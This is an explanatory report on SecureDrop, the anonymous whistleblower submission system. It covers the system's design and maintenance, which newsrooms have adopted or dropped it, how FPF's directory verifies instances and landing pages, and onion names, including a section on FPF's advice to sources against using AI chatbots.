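# SecureDrop in newsrooms: who runs it, how its directory works, and what is known of its use

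## What SecureDrop is and what a newsroom takes on by running it

SecureDrop is free, open-source software that news organizations use to receive documents and messages from people who want to stay anonymous. Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), a US nonprofit, develops the software. Each organization runs its own copy, called an instance, on servers it controls. FPF runs no central service and has no access to other organizations' instances. Dozens of news organizations have an instance, including The New York Times and ProPublica.

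SecureDrop exists because ordinary channels leave records with outside companies. When a source emails or phones a reporter, the email provider or phone company logs the contact, and investigators can go to that company instead of the newsroom. According to SecureDrop's manual, the authorities in many recent US leak prosecutions could do this in secret, so the news organization had no chance to fight the demand. They could get both the content of messages and the metadata (who contacted whom, and when). SecureDrop removes the outside companies from the exchange, so anyone who wants the data has to serve a legal order on the news organization itself.

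A reporter's honesty is not enough to protect a source. If a court summons the reporter, or police search the newsroom with a warrant, whatever the reporter knows about the source is at risk, so it is safer for the newsroom never to learn the name. In *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop*, FPF engineer Myers (2025) contrasts a political insider, who can meet a reporter for coffee unnoticed, with a contractor or civil servant who has no press contacts and has to write to a tips address. Such a source needs the newsroom's key to encrypt a message, but strangers cannot exchange keys in advance. Myers argues that journalists, unlike their sources, do not need to hide, so a newsroom can publish its key.

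Kevin Poulsen, a *Wired* editor and former hacker, had the idea for SecureDrop. WikiLeaks had shown that an anonymous drop box could work, but it was a middleman between sources and the press, and Poulsen wanted the box inside the newsroom, according to the Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project*. He brought in Aaron Swartz, a programmer and information activist who had helped found Reddit. They worked on it in their spare time during 2012 and called it DeadDrop, after the hiding places where spies leave each other messages. James Dolan, a security expert, designed the protected server environment around Swartz's code. Swartz finished a first version in December 2012 and died by suicide the next month. *The New Yorker* launched the system as Strongbox in May 2013, during an uproar over the US government's seizure of Associated Press phone logs in a leak investigation. FPF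 took over the project that October and renamed it SecureDrop.

### One submission, step by step

Before it covers any software, SecureDrop's documentation advises sources to find a place with public Wi-Fi, such as a coffee shop, and to bring their own computer. They should not use a phone or tablet, and should never use a workplace machine.

On that computer the source installs and opens Tor Browser. The Tor network relays traffic through several computers, so the source's internet provider cannot see which site the source is visiting, and the site cannot see where the source is. The source then enters the newsroom's onion address, which ends in .onion and works only through Tor. The address in BBC News' *A guide to using SecureDrop* has 56 letters and digits before that ending. If Tor Browser still allows JavaScript (programs that a website runs in the browser), a banner on the instance's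 first page urges the source to turn it off.

Next the server displays a codename, a random phrase of seven words that serves as both username and password. Myers puts the dictionary at seven thousand words, which allows about 8 × 10²⁶ phrases. That is roughly the number of random passwords of fifteen letters and digits, but a phrase is much easier to remember. SecureDrop's *How to submit* tells sources to memorize the codename and destroy any written copy. The source's computer doesn't store it, so anyone who forgets it has to start over as a new source.

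The source can now type a message, upload a file, or both. SecureDrop accepts one file at a time, up to 500 megabytes. A source can put several documents in a ZIP archive, but anyone with a file over the limit has to message the journalists first to arrange another way to send it.

When the material arrives, the server encrypts it with the newsroom's public key and writes it to disk. Only the matching private key can decrypt it, and the newsroom keeps that key on a different computer. Tor protects the material in transit, but the server briefly holds a readable copy before encrypting it, so an intruder who controlled the server could read new submissions as they came in. End-to-end encryption, in which the source's own computer encrypts the file, would prevent this, but it would require running JavaScript in the source's browser, which FPF asks sources to disable.

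A journalist checks the instance regularly, also through Tor, at a separate onion address that admits only authorized users. The journalist downloads the files and decrypts them on the computer that holds the private key. Nater, Santana and Wahl, in a paper for an MIT course, note that the journalist sees a different codename from the one the source uses to log in, so the login phrase does not appear on the newsroom's screen. If the journalist writes back, the reply waits on the server, and the source has to log in again to check for it because the newsroom has no address to send an alert to. After each visit, the source logs out and restarts Tor Browser, which clears the session.

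All this is clunky compared with Signal, the encrypted messaging app that many reporters already use. FPF built a prototype of SecureDrop on Signal's protocol, but it did not fit because Signal keeps changing its encryption keys during a conversation, and each device has to store the current state. As Myers explains, a source's computer should hold no trace of the contact once Tor Browser closes, so seven words that the source remembers must replace the stored data.

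### Equipment, people and time

An instance needs two servers. The application server runs SecureDrop, and the monitor server watches it and sends email alerts when there is a problem. Both sit behind a dedicated firewall on the organization's own premises. This location is both a legal and a technical precaution. Investigators could take a warrant to a commercial data center without the newsroom's knowledge, but if the servers are in the office, they have to come to the newsroom. Myers adds that a search of a newspaper attracts far more publicity. Several outlets cannot share one instance, because a court could serve its order on whoever operated the server, and the other outlets might never find out.

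FPF prices its recommended hardware at $2,200 to $2,400. Staff time is probably the larger commitment. The newsroom needs an administrator who is comfortable with the Linux command line, and a backup for when that person is on holiday. Installation takes the administrator at least a day, and FPF recommends setting aside a week to finish and test it. Teaching a group of journalists to use the system well takes at least another day, and training a whole newsroom may take a week or more. After that, someone has to keep checking the inbox. All journalist accounts share it, so FPF suggests that one to three people check it and agree on who answers which source. FPF will visit to install the system and train staff under a paid support agreement. It charges no fee to smaller organizations that cover its travel.

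In SecureDrop's older arrangement for reading submissions, a journalist downloads the encrypted files on a computer running Tails, an operating system that starts from a USB stick and keeps nothing after shutdown. The journalist then carries the files on a thumb drive or DVD to a second computer, the Secure Viewing Station, which holds the private key and never goes online. This separation from the internet is called an "air gap". Malware in a submission may still run on the second computer, but it has no connection through which to send anything out.

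The air gap slows journalists down, and people under pressure find ways around it. In the project notes for SecureDrop Workstation, FPF's developers worried that the slow routine might lead newsrooms to rely on the system less and journalists to improvise shortcuts. A journalist could also break the isolation by accidentally starting the wrong computer from the viewing station's USB stick. Security updates may be delayed too, because an administrator has to carry them by hand to a machine that never connects to a network.

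SecureDrop Workstation, FPF's replacement, is a single laptop that does both jobs. It runs Qubes OS, an operating system that divides one computer into isolated compartments. FPF ended the pilot stage in 2024, and its *SecureDrop Workstation 1.0.0 released* announced a beta open to more newsrooms. A newer edition of SecureDrop's manual describes only the Workstation, but it repeats the old hardware price and still lists an air-gapped computer among the purchases, so that price may not apply to the Workstation.

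The laptop holds the private key and decrypted submissions, and it is connected to the internet. In SecureDrop's *Keeping the Workstation secure*, FPF therefore tells newsrooms to store it in a locked room with restricted access. Errors in the laptop's software also matter more, because software now provides the separation that newsrooms used to get by keeping a machine offline.

### Two repairs

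In 2013, the first team to audit SecureDrop, a University of Washington group working with the security expert Bruce Schneier, gave up trying to install it after thirty hours. FPF has since automated much of the installation, but a newsroom still has to maintain its instance for as long as it runs, and some of that work comes up without warning.

In 2017 FPF's engineers found a flaw that had been in the installer for three years. The installer downloads supporting software from servers run by volunteers and should check a digital signature on each package, but it skipped the check for three packages. An attacker who knew when a newsroom was installing SecureDrop, and who could intercept its traffic in the few seconds when those packages were downloaded, could have slipped in malicious code. That code could have let the attacker read submissions on the server, but not trace the sources' internet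 addresses. The Intercept, an investigative news site, thought it highly unlikely that anyone had done this to its server, but it still shut down its old servers and installed SecureDrop from scratch on new hardware. It also generated new encryption keys, which gave the instance a new onion address. Its staff restored existing accounts from a backup, but advised sources to make contact once through the old account and then open a new one.

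FPF recommended the same course only to organizations with a government among their adversaries. CyberScoop reported that the developers thought only a government could probably have carried out the attack. Each newsroom therefore had to decide who its adversaries were and whether the remote possibility of an attack justified setting up new servers and a new address for sources to find.

The flaw that FPF patched in November 2026 was in the permission rules for the Workstation's compartments, or qubes. When a journalist plugs in a USB drive or a printer, the Workstation hands it to a qube set aside for that purpose. An attacker who managed to run code inside one of these qubes could also have taken over any other connected device, such as a webcam or a Bluetooth adapter. These qubes have no network connection, and the system discards their contents after use, but a Bluetooth adapter might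 have given an intruder a way out of the laptop or a place to survive a restart. FPF knew of no attack that had used the flaw. It scored 6.3 on a standard ten-point scale, ordinarily a medium rating, but FPF classed it as high because the whole system depends on confidentiality.

The patch came out on 17 November, and FPF said in SecureDrop's release notice that Workstations would install it automatically. Two days later, in SecureDrop's *Advisory*, FPF asked administrators to check the Qubes device menu for webcams, microphones and other peripherals and, where the laptop allowed it, to disable them in the firmware settings. FPF also gave them a command for searching the laptop's logs for signs of past misuse. It warned that a suspicious entry could have an innocent cause and asked administrators to contact it about any they found. FPF paid the researcher who reported the flaw $2,000.

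Most upkeep is more routine than this. In October 2026 journalists found they could not export files to encrypted USB drives, because a change to the Workstation's kernel had blocked the modules that unlock them. FPF issued a fix through SecureDrop's automatic updates. On 1 December another update replaced the Fedora system underneath the Workstation, shortly before support for the old one ended.

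### Making it lighter

Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) has reduced the work mainly through automatic updates, most clearly on the servers. The servers run Ubuntu, which has to be upgraded to a new version every few years, and past upgrades meant downtime and a full reinstallation of every server. In 2025 FPF automated the move from Ubuntu 20.04 to 24.04, and most instances needed no action from the administrator, according to FPF's review of the year.

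For journalists, the larger change is SecureDrop Inbox, the application in which they read and answer submissions on the Workstation. It replaces SecureDrop Client, which began as a prototype and whose design made new features slow to build. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The new SecureDrop Inbox is coming*, FPF started a complete rewrite in July 2025 and scheduled the release for mid-April 2026. Inbox can search the text of messages and resume interrupted downloads. It can handle at least 1,500 sources without slowing down, compared with a few hundred for Client, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop Inbox offers new features, improvements*.

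Synchronizing, which updates the laptop's copy of the inbox from the server, fell from five minutes to ten seconds, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's (FPF) *2025 Impact Report*. That is FPF's own pre-release figure, and it cannot hold for every newsroom because Tor connection speeds and inbox sizes vary. Even a roughly similar improvement would matter to someone who has to check for tips every day. Switching to Inbox took little effort because it arrived in a routine update, and FPF said in *SecureDrop Inbox 1.0.0 released* that newsrooms would have the old Client as a fallback for one month.

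Before the release, the Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) hired a security firm, X41 D-Sec, to examine the new Inbox code. In February 2026 the auditors found four vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and three low, and considered none of them easy to exploit. FPF has postponed two of the fixes because they also require changes to the server. The auditors' other observations included the encryption of submissions on the server and the lack of any barrier between one journalist's access and another's. FPF concedes in *Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed* that both come from SecureDrop's basic architecture rather than from Inbox.

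A newsroom that runs SecureDrop also has to keep servers in its office, and no update to the laptop can remove that need. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at FPF and cryptographers at ETH Zurich, calls this a "burdensome requirement". Under the present design, a newsroom could not safely move to a rented cloud server, because a court could compel the hosting company to hand over information that the server had not yet encrypted. The paper's new protocol would encrypt messages end to end between the source's browser and the journalist, and would still store nothing on the source's computer. FPF plans to adopt it and scheduled the first integration work for 2026.

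## Which news organizations have run SecureDrop since 2013

The New Yorker opened Strongbox in May 2013. The next known launches came that October, two weeks after FPF took over the software. Forbes opened an instance called SafeSource, and Bivol, an investigative site in Bulgaria, opened one the next day. ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, followed in January 2014. The Intercept had an instance in February 2014, the month it began publishing, and so did the San Francisco Bay Guardian, an alternative weekly that called its version BayLeaks. The Washington Post and The Guardian launched theirs almost simultaneously in June 2014, a year after both began publishing documents Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency.

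Canada's Globe and Mail joined in March 2015. CBC and Radio-Canada, the English and French arms of the country's public broadcaster, joined in January 2016. The Associated Press (AP) launched its own instance in October 2016, more than three years after the seizure of its phone logs. The New York Times and BuzzFeed News followed that December, and USA Today in February 2017. Australia's ABC launched in November 2019, five months after police searched its Sydney headquarters over leaked military documents.

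It is harder to establish whether each outlet still runs SecureDrop than when it started. The best evidence is usually the outlet's own page of contact instructions for sources. The next best is a copy of FPF's directory from 4 April 2024, contained in a list of mainstream websites reachable through Tor. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, keeps the list, and by 2024 it took its SecureDrop entries automatically from the directory. Ecosyste.ms' *Real-World Onion Sites* preserves the 4 April version, which has 33 SecureDrop entries. Tor Project's *SecureDrop*, a page saved in May 2026, also lists The New York Times and The Washington Post as users.

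| Outlet | Launch | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker | May 2013 | Missing from the April 2024 directory |
| Forbes | October 2013 | In the April 2024 directory |
| ProPublica | January 2014 | Lapsed, then returned; on its tips page in October 2026 |
| The Intercept | February 2014 | In the April 2024 directory; not among the contact methods on its tips page in November 2026 |
| San Francisco Bay Guardian | February 2014 | Newspaper closed in October 2014 |
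| The Washington Post | June 2014 | A user in May 2026 |
| The Guardian | June 2014 | In the April 2024 directory; still offered in 2025 |
| The Globe and Mail | March 2015 | In the April 2024 directory |
| Radio-Canada | January 2016 | Not responding in December 2019 |
| CBC | January 2016 | In the April 2024 directory |
| Associated Press | October 2016 | Lapsed, then returned after the November 2024 election |
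| The New York Times | December 2016 | A user in May 2026 |
| BuzzFeed News | December 2016 | Newsroom closed in 2023 |
| USA Today | February 2017 | Missing from the April 2024 directory |
| ABC (Australia) | November 2019 | Missing from the April 2024 directory |

Radio-Canada may not have stopped using SecureDrop. The short onion name for CBC's instance in 2024 was "cbcrc", which suggests that the two services had begun sharing it.

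### Outside the United States, and outside newsrooms

The best-known adopters are American, but 20 of the 33 directory entries in April 2024 belonged to organizations or people elsewhere. Six were Nordic: the newspapers Aftenposten and Dagbladet and the broadcaster NRK in Norway, the newspaper Aftonbladet in Sweden, and the broadcasters DR and TV2 in Denmark. Three were German: Der Spiegel, Süddeutsche Zeitung and taz. Three were Canadian: CBC, The Globe and Mail and the Toronto Star. Al Jazeera, the Financial Times and the French investigative site Disclose were also listed.

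Organizations that don't publish news have also run SecureDrop instances. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) opened one in May 2016. CPJ (2016) invited journalists to use it to report attacks on press freedom, or to ask for help when their work had put them in danger. The April 2024 directory included the Austrian privacy group NOYB, a social science institute at Harvard, and Whistleblower Aid, which gives legal help to people who expose wrongdoing. Toronto Crime Stoppers, which collects tips about crimes, had an instance in 2019.

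A few journalists have run SecureDrop on their own. Barton Gellman, who reported on the Snowden documents for The Washington Post, had an instance in 2019, as did the French reporter Jean-Marc Manach. The Italian journalist Stefania Maurizi, who worked on the WikiLeaks and Snowden files, was still offering hers in September 2026. In *SECURE CONTACTS*, Maurizi asks sources with very sensitive material to use SecureDrop and not to email or phone, even with encryption. She warns them that no channel is perfectly secure.

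### How many instances there are

In early 2016 FPF's directory listed 24 instances. Thirteen belonged to news organizations, three to independent journalists and eight to nonprofit activist groups, according to the Tow Center. FPF estimated that about 30 instances were running, including some not yet public. More than 80 organizations were on its waiting list for help with installation.

Freedom of the Press Foundation counted SecureDrop instances of every kind as newsrooms when it announced the Tow Center's study, writing that "over thirty news organizations" were using the system. If the directory was typical, little more than half of those instances belonged to newsrooms.

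Later totals are higher, though each counts something slightly different. A personal blog post from December 2017, *SecureDrop protects the anonymity of whistle-blowers* (2017), put the number at more than 36 news organizations. In December 2019, *Real-World Onion Sites* (Muffett, 2019) listed more than 50 organizations of all kinds and two individuals. Muffett was still trying to include instances missing from the directory run by Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF). On a page saved in May 2024, FPF said "more than 70 organizations" were using the software. For 2025, it counted 67 newsrooms. By July 2026, FPF's project page, *SecureDrop*, gave the figure as "more than 60 media organizations".

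FPF's last three figures do not establish a slow decline, although they look like one when read in order. "More than 60" is consistent with 67, and a round number on a website may go unrevised for years. The 2024 figure also covers organizations, while the 2025 figure covers newsrooms. About 28 of the 33 entries in the April 2024 directory were news organizations. If the same proportion held across 70 organizations, about 60 would have been newsrooms, and 67 a year later would be an increase.

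The gap between FPF's total and its own directory is harder to explain. In 2016 the total was about 30 and the directory had 24 entries. By spring 2024 the total was more than 70, but the directory had only 33 entries. Perhaps many more newsrooms now keep their instances off the public list, or perhaps the total included some that were no longer running. FPF has no access to the servers, so it cannot count the ones that are switched on. The *Whistleblower Support Directory* from Hush Line, a rival tipline service, does not settle the question either. It had 24 SecureDrop listings in August 2026, but Hush Line does not explain there how it gathered them.

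The directory listed 13 news organizations in early 2016 and about 28 in April 2024, so the number of newsrooms that openly offered SecureDrop roughly doubled in eight years. The 2024 count is well short of the roughly 110 instances that would have been running if everyone on the waiting list had set up SecureDrop and nobody had left.

### Who left, and who came back

Fewer than half of the organizations on Muffett's 2019 list were in the directory in April 2024. Reuters, NBC News, The Wall Street Journal, USA Today, Wired, Vice and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists were no longer listed. New entries, including CNN, Der Spiegel, TechCrunch and the Toronto Star, partly offset the departures. Some of this turnover comes from a change in how Muffett compiled the list, since an unlisted instance could appear in 2019 but not in 2024.

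Saved copies of SecureDrop's home page narrow down when two organizations left the directory. The page showed only six organizations at a time, so it can't be used to count the total. It still featured Lucy Parsons Labs, a police accountability group, in May 2022, and it featured The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covered technology, that June. Neither was in the directory two years later.

Some unmaintained SecureDrop instances probably became unreachable in 2021, when Tor dropped support for short onion addresses. To stay reachable, each organization had to set up a long address and tell its sources about it. The address that CPJ published in 2016 had 16 characters before ".onion", while every SecureDrop address in the April 2024 directory had 56.

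Some outlets disappeared from the lists because they went out of business, so their absence is not evidence that they were unhappy with SecureDrop. The San Francisco Bay Guardian closed eight months after it launched BayLeaks. Gawker, one of the newsrooms in the Tow Center's study, shut down in August 2016, and BuzzFeed News closed in 2023.

Outlets that are still publishing are harder to classify, because a missing entry does not prove that an outlet gave up SecureDrop. HuffPost was not in the April 2024 directory, but in October 2026 it was still giving sources an onion address and a short onion name for its instance. Documented's *Secure Drop* offered an instance in March 2026, and BBC News publishes a guide to its own. Neither outlet was in the 2024 directory, and The Economist, another later adopter, was also missing. These three may have started using SecureDrop after April 2024 or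 may already have been running it unlisted.

An organization can also be listed in the directory when its instance appears to be down. Apache, a Belgian investigative site, was in the directory in April 2024, but Muffett's automated checker had failed to find the site's onion address in each of its last fourteen attempts. A tips page can stay online after the server it describes has shut down. An outsider can be sure that an instance is up only by visiting it, and even then cannot tell whether anyone is reading the inbox.

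ProPublica and AP are the two clearest cases of news organizations returning to SecureDrop. AP's address was still in circulation in December 2017. Two years later, Muffett had moved AP to a group of sites on his list that had apparently stopped responding, and he no longer listed ProPublica's instance. Neither organization was in the SecureDrop directory in April 2024. Both reinstated SecureDrop after Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, part of what Freedom of the Press Foundation describes as "a wave of renewed newsroom interest".

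FPF does not explain why the ProPublica and AP instances had lapsed. If both had already gone by the end of 2019, the retirement of short addresses came too late to be the cause. ProPublica kept an onion version of its news site throughout, so it had not given up on Tor. Staffing is a plausible explanation. The Tow Center found that in a few newsrooms a single technically skilled reporter ran the whole system, and that when such a reporter left, the instance went offline. But there is no public evidence that this happened at either organization.

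### Why a newsroom might choose something else

In November 2026 FPF published a reply to a newsroom that wanted a secure tipline and could not decide between FPF's own SecureDrop, Signal and the many other options. Martin Shelton, who works on digital security at FPF, writes in *Ask a security trainer* that the choice depends on the newsroom, and he lists questions to help newsrooms decide.

Shelton asks whether the newsroom works with people who do not want even its own staff to identify them, and how likely someone is to legally demand what arrives through the tipline. A newsroom that expects both has good reason to accept the cost and upkeep of a SecureDrop instance. The answers to other questions can be reasons not to run one. These questions cover the budget, the team's technical skills, how often sensitive tips arrive, where the receiving device will sit and who can get to it, and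 which channels are legal in the region. Shelton also asks which channels the intended sources will realistically use, and a phone app has an obvious advantage there over a separate browser and a seven-word codename.

The Intercept, which rebuilt its SecureDrop instance in 2017, appears to have moved away from the system. On its page for sources, last revised in June 2026, it now suggests Signal, email and post but not SecureDrop, and gives no reason. Signal keeps little metadata, and a reporter can publish a username instead of a phone number. The Intercept advises sources to contact it from a separate phone if they can, and to set messages to disappear.

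In August 2019 The Intercept examined all seven indictments for leaking restricted government documents brought since Trump first took office. Some of the evidence came from Signal and WhatsApp messages that defendants had not deleted from their phones. SecureDrop leaves no such message history on a source's device. But prosecutors also relied on workplace computers, logs of who had opened which document, and records of ordinary calls and texts. SecureDrop cannot erase an employer's logs, so if an employer records every document that staff open, a source's choice of tipline may matter less than how many colleagues opened the same file.

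Sources who use Signal also have to make sure they are writing to the right person. ProPublica has seen people impersonate its reporters on Signal and by email, and it tells sources to check a reporter's details against the staff pages on its website. The Intercept has changed the username of its Signal tipline and asks sources not to use the old one. SecureDrop sources have a similar problem, because they need a trustworthy copy of the onion address.

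Many newsrooms accept tips through several channels. ProPublica offers an encrypted web form, Signal, postal mail and SecureDrop. The form is the most convenient for the newsroom because it asks which organization or federal agency the tip concerns, and ProPublica uses the answer to pass the tip to the reporter who covers that agency. Only ProPublica can read what a source submits, but the form requires JavaScript and either an email address or a Signal contact. Sources who don't want to give ProPublica their contact details can use SecureDrop instead.

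Hosted services remove the need for a server in the newsroom. Hush Line's *Open Source Whistleblower Software Without Self-Hosting* advertises encrypted, anonymous tiplines that users don't have to install or maintain. The company shows the logos of Reuters, NPR, Bloomberg and the BBC, but they link to the accounts of individual journalists. Part of the appeal is that a reporter can open a tipline without persuading an employer to buy equipment. In August 2026 Hush Line's directory had 642 entries for journalists. The drawback is that an outside company again stands between source and reporter. End-to-end encryption would hide the messages from the company, but not necessarily the fact that someone had used the service.

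The Guardian tried another approach in June 2025, when it added Secure Messaging to its news app, a feature it had built with computer scientists at the University of Cambridge. Every copy of the app regularly sends small encrypted messages to The Guardian's servers, and nearly all of them are decoys. When a reader writes to a journalist, the real message replaces a decoy, so someone watching the network sees the same traffic from a source as from any other reader. Using Tor can itself attract attention, and The Intercept warns sources about this if they might be the only Tor user at work. Millions of people, by contrast, have a news app on their phones. The Guardian kept SecureDrop, and in 2025 it still directed sources there if they could use Tor without anyone monitoring them.

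## How the directory admits, checks and removes instances

The 56 characters of an onion address don't show who owns it. Tor ensures that a source reaches the server at the address they entered, but it cannot confirm that the server belongs to the newsroom. SecureDrop is free, so anyone can install it and make it look like another organization's instance. A source who uses a false address gives the material to an impostor, who can also reply in the newsroom's name and ask who the source is. Tor would still hide the source's location, but the documents alone might be enough for an employer to work out who sent them.

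Sources find a newsroom's onion address on its landing page, a page on its ordinary website where an attacker could plant a false address. In *Landing Page*, a chapter of SecureDrop's administrators' manual, FPF warns newsrooms to protect the page against this. FPF's directory gives sources a second copy of the address on a separate website, securedrop.org.

In 2015, The Intercept added HTTPS, the standard encryption for websites, to its onion site as another safeguard. Tor already encrypted the connection, but HTTPS was meant to give sources more assurance that they had not reached an impostor, according to The Intercept's *SecureDrop Tor Hidden Service Now Uses HTTPS* (2015). HTTPS is still optional for an instance.

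### Comparing the two addresses

In SecureDrop's *Before You Submit*, FPF advises sources to compare the address on the landing page with the one in the directory, using Tor Browser for both. If the two differ, the source should not submit anything yet and should report the mismatch to FPF, which has its own onion address for such reports. FPF corrects the directory if the error is there.

The comparison reveals a false address if an attacker has altered only one of the two websites, or if someone has posted the address on social media or on a copy of a newspaper's site. But the source has to check all 56 characters, because an attacker with enough computing power can generate an address that starts with the same few characters as the real one.

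Two addresses can also differ for an innocent reason. The Intercept got a new address when it rebuilt its SecureDrop in 2017, and announced it to readers in *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017). Any directory entry or bookmark that still had the old address would have been wrong. A source cannot tell from outside whether a mismatch is innocent or the work of an impostor, so FPF asks sources to wait.

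Comparing addresses does not help if an attacker has taken over the genuine server, because both copies of the address still match. The installer flaw that prompted The Intercept's rebuild could have allowed such a takeover. It also does not help to compare addresses if an attacker has changed both websites, or has infected the source's computer and controls what the browser displays.

### Getting listed

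A newsroom that wants to join the directory first prepares a landing page. The page must explain how SecureDrop works and how to reach the instance, and disclose the risks of using it. FPF provides sample text that newsrooms can adapt. The newsroom then submits a request through a form on securedrop.org, and FPF verifies the instance. FPF's manual contains detailed rules for the landing page but little information about verification, such as how staff confirm that a request comes from the organization named on the form.

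Most of the rules protect people who have not opened Tor Browser yet. Many sources will first see the landing page in an ordinary browser, because they learn from the page that they need Tor. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that develops Tor, describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" with similar pages that direct people to blocked websites. Visitors to such a page may not yet have the protection it explains how to get, so some information will leak.

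Five of FPF's rules are strict requirements for a listing. One is that the landing page, including every image and script on it, must use HTTPS. HTTPS usually lets whoever runs the Wi-Fi network or internet connection see only the name of the news site, which all its ordinary readers visit too. Without it, they can see which page a visitor opened and could alter the onion address shown on it.

The page must also be free of third-party analytics, trackers and advertising. These make the visitor's browser contact an outside company, which can record the visitor's internet address and the page they were reading. Investigators could then get that record from the company. According to FPF, some news organizations drew heavy criticism when they launched SecureDrop because their landing pages contained trackers. FPF has the same objection to content delivery networks such as Cloudflare, which deliver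 pages on a website's behalf and can therefore see who requests them. However, it only asks newsrooms to "consider avoiding" these networks.

Onion addresses must appear as plain text, not clickable links. If someone clicked one in an ordinary browser, the page would fail to load, and the browser might first look up the address on a domain name server. Anyone watching those lookups would learn that the person had tried to reach a SecureDrop instance.

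Direct links to securedrop.org are also forbidden. HTTPS would hide which page a visitor read, but not that they had connected to a site devoted to SecureDrop. FPF treats its own websites as a risk for the same reason, and SecureDrop's guide for sources warns readers that their internet provider may already have a record of their visit. A newsroom that wants to refer sources to FPF can print FPF's onion address, again as plain text.

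The remaining strict rule is that the newsroom must set Referrer-Policy to "no-referrer". When someone follows a link, the browser can send the new site the address they came from, so a visitor who clicked through from the landing page to download Tor Browser might reveal which newspaper they had been reading. This setting stops the browser from sending that address.

FPF also requires landing pages to have an address such as organization.com/securedrop rather than securedrop.organization.com, with exceptions only in "rare extenuating circumstances". HTTPS encrypts whatever follows the slash, but an observer can often read the domain name, which in the second address includes "securedrop". ProPublica and The Guardian both once used subdomains of this kind for their landing pages, so someone watching a reader's connection could have distinguished a visit to the SecureDrop page from a visit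 to read the news.

The rest is advice. FPF recommends several other browser security settings, but considers them case by case and may list an instance without them. It also advises newsrooms to:

- keep no log of visits to the landing page
- host fonts and scripts themselves, so that the visitor's browser does not contact another company
- monitor the page for unexpected changes, which would help them notice a planted address
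- test the page in Tor Browser, because some websites block Tor users or make them solve a puzzle first

Some of the advice aims to make visits to the landing page less conspicuous. In SecureDrop's *Whole Site Changes*, FPF suggests that a newsroom's other pages could load the landing page in the background for a random share of readers, after a random delay, to make it harder for an observer to tell who opened it on purpose. FPF also suggests printing the address in the newspaper, so that sources have a copy that hackers couldn't change.

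### The warning about AI chatbots

FPF changed its sample text for landing pages in September 2026. The new version tells sources not to use any service linked to their identity while they prepare to contact a newsroom. This includes AI chatbots, and search engines when the user is logged in, because "your prompt and search histories may be used against you". The older text warned that sources' online behavior could give them away, for example if they regularly checked the publication's website or social media, but it did not mention chatbots.

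In SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots*, FPF is concerned about sources using chatbots to research how to leak and to get help with the material itself. The second use is probably more dangerous, because a source who asks a chatbot to summarize or tidy up a document may leave the chatbot company with a copy, attached to a named account and dated before the story appeared. SecureDrop keeps outside companies out of the exchange between source and newsroom, but it can't control what the source did beforehand.

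FPF added similar warnings to its own instructions for sources, including a guide that sources can open inside Tor Browser. It "strongly" recommends that newsrooms update their landing pages, but did not announce this as a new condition for staying in the directory.

### Checks after admission

A landing page that met the rules when it was admitted may break them later, for instance if a redesign of the newspaper's website brings the trackers back. FPF therefore has an automated scanner that checks landing pages for security, and its code is in the public repository for securedrop.org. The scanner checks every landing page in the directory unless the person running it names particular sites. The results appear on each instance's page in the directory, where sources can also see them.

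The directory is also available in a machine-readable form that other people's software can download. Muffett's list of onion sites draws on it, and he tells anyone who finds a mistake in a SecureDrop entry to have it corrected on securedrop.org. Because his SecureDrop entries are copied from the directory, a source cannot use them as an independent check on an address.

FPF has a separate tool, *sdstatus*, for checking the instances themselves. By default, it contacts each instance on the machine-readable list through Tor, but users can supply other addresses. It records whether the instance answered and, if so, which version of SecureDrop it runs, which languages it supports and the fingerprint of the newsroom's encryption key, a short code that identifies the key. Administrators can use the fingerprint to confirm that they have the right key when they rebuild one of their computers.

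Anyone can request this information from any instance, which makes it easy to find newsrooms that have fallen behind on updates. An attacker could look for them in the same way. The information comes from the server it describes, so an intruder in full control of the server could falsify it.

A source can reasonably conclude from a listing that FPF has verified the instance and has the listed onion address on record for it. The scan results add some evidence about the landing page. Neither shows what happens to a document after it arrives. SecureDrop reminds sources that FPF has no access to the instance, so FPF cannot see whether someone has broken into the server, which journalists read the submissions or when anyone last opened the inbox. It also cannot guarantee that a reporter will remove identifying details from a leaked document before showing it to others.

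### Onion names

Inclusion in the directory also makes an instance eligible for an onion name, a short substitute for the 56-character address. The example in SecureDrop's manual is a fictional newspaper called The New York World. Its full address would be:

sdolvtfhatvsysc6l34d65ymdwxcujausv7k5jk4cy5ttzhjoi6fzvyd.onion

With an onion name, its sources could type this instead:

nyworld.securedrop.tor.onion

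A newsroom can ask for any name that clearly corresponds to its own. If two organizations in different countries share a name, FPF may add a country code.

Tor Project introduced onion names in June 2020, presenting them as a proof of concept in *Tor Browser 9.5 makes onion services easier to find and use* (2020). It had developed them with FPF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. The names relied on EFF's HTTPS Everywhere, a browser extension that used lists of rules to send people to the encrypted versions of websites. Such rules could also send people from a short name to a long address.

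FPF maintains the rules that match each name to an address and signs them with a cryptographic key so that Tor Browser can check that they are authentic. EFF had signed its own rule lists for the same reason. Tor Browser downloads new versions of FPF's rules automatically. When a source types an onion name, the browser looks it up in its downloaded copy, so the lookup doesn't reveal to any outside server which newsroom the source is trying to reach.

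Tor Browser later stopped using HTTPS Everywhere because it had its own HTTPS-only mode. The developer Pier Angelo Vendrame wrote code that let the browser keep reading the rules without the extension, mainly for SecureDrop. Tor Project's *Onion Names* dates the change to mid-2022. The names still work only in Tor Browser on desktop, not on phones.

Tor Project also points out that users of such a system have to trust the organization that manages the rules, which here is FPF. Anyone who obtained FPF's signing key and could get a false list to Tor Browser might redirect the onion name of every newsroom in the directory. Sources rely on FPF alone if they type only the short name, and on the newsroom as well if they compare the full addresses. FPF recommends that landing pages give both the short name and the full address, so that sources can check each against the directory and use the full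 address if the short name fails. The hacker magazine 2600 does this on its SecureDrop page.

The system of readable onion names may not last in its present form. Tor Project's *Some news from the Onionspace, December 2025* (2025) says that it "does not scale" and announces research into other ways of giving onion sites readable addresses. Tor Project has promised FPF that it will keep supporting onion names in some form, but their format may change. Newsrooms would then have to tell their sources the new names.

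### Removal, and instances that were never listed

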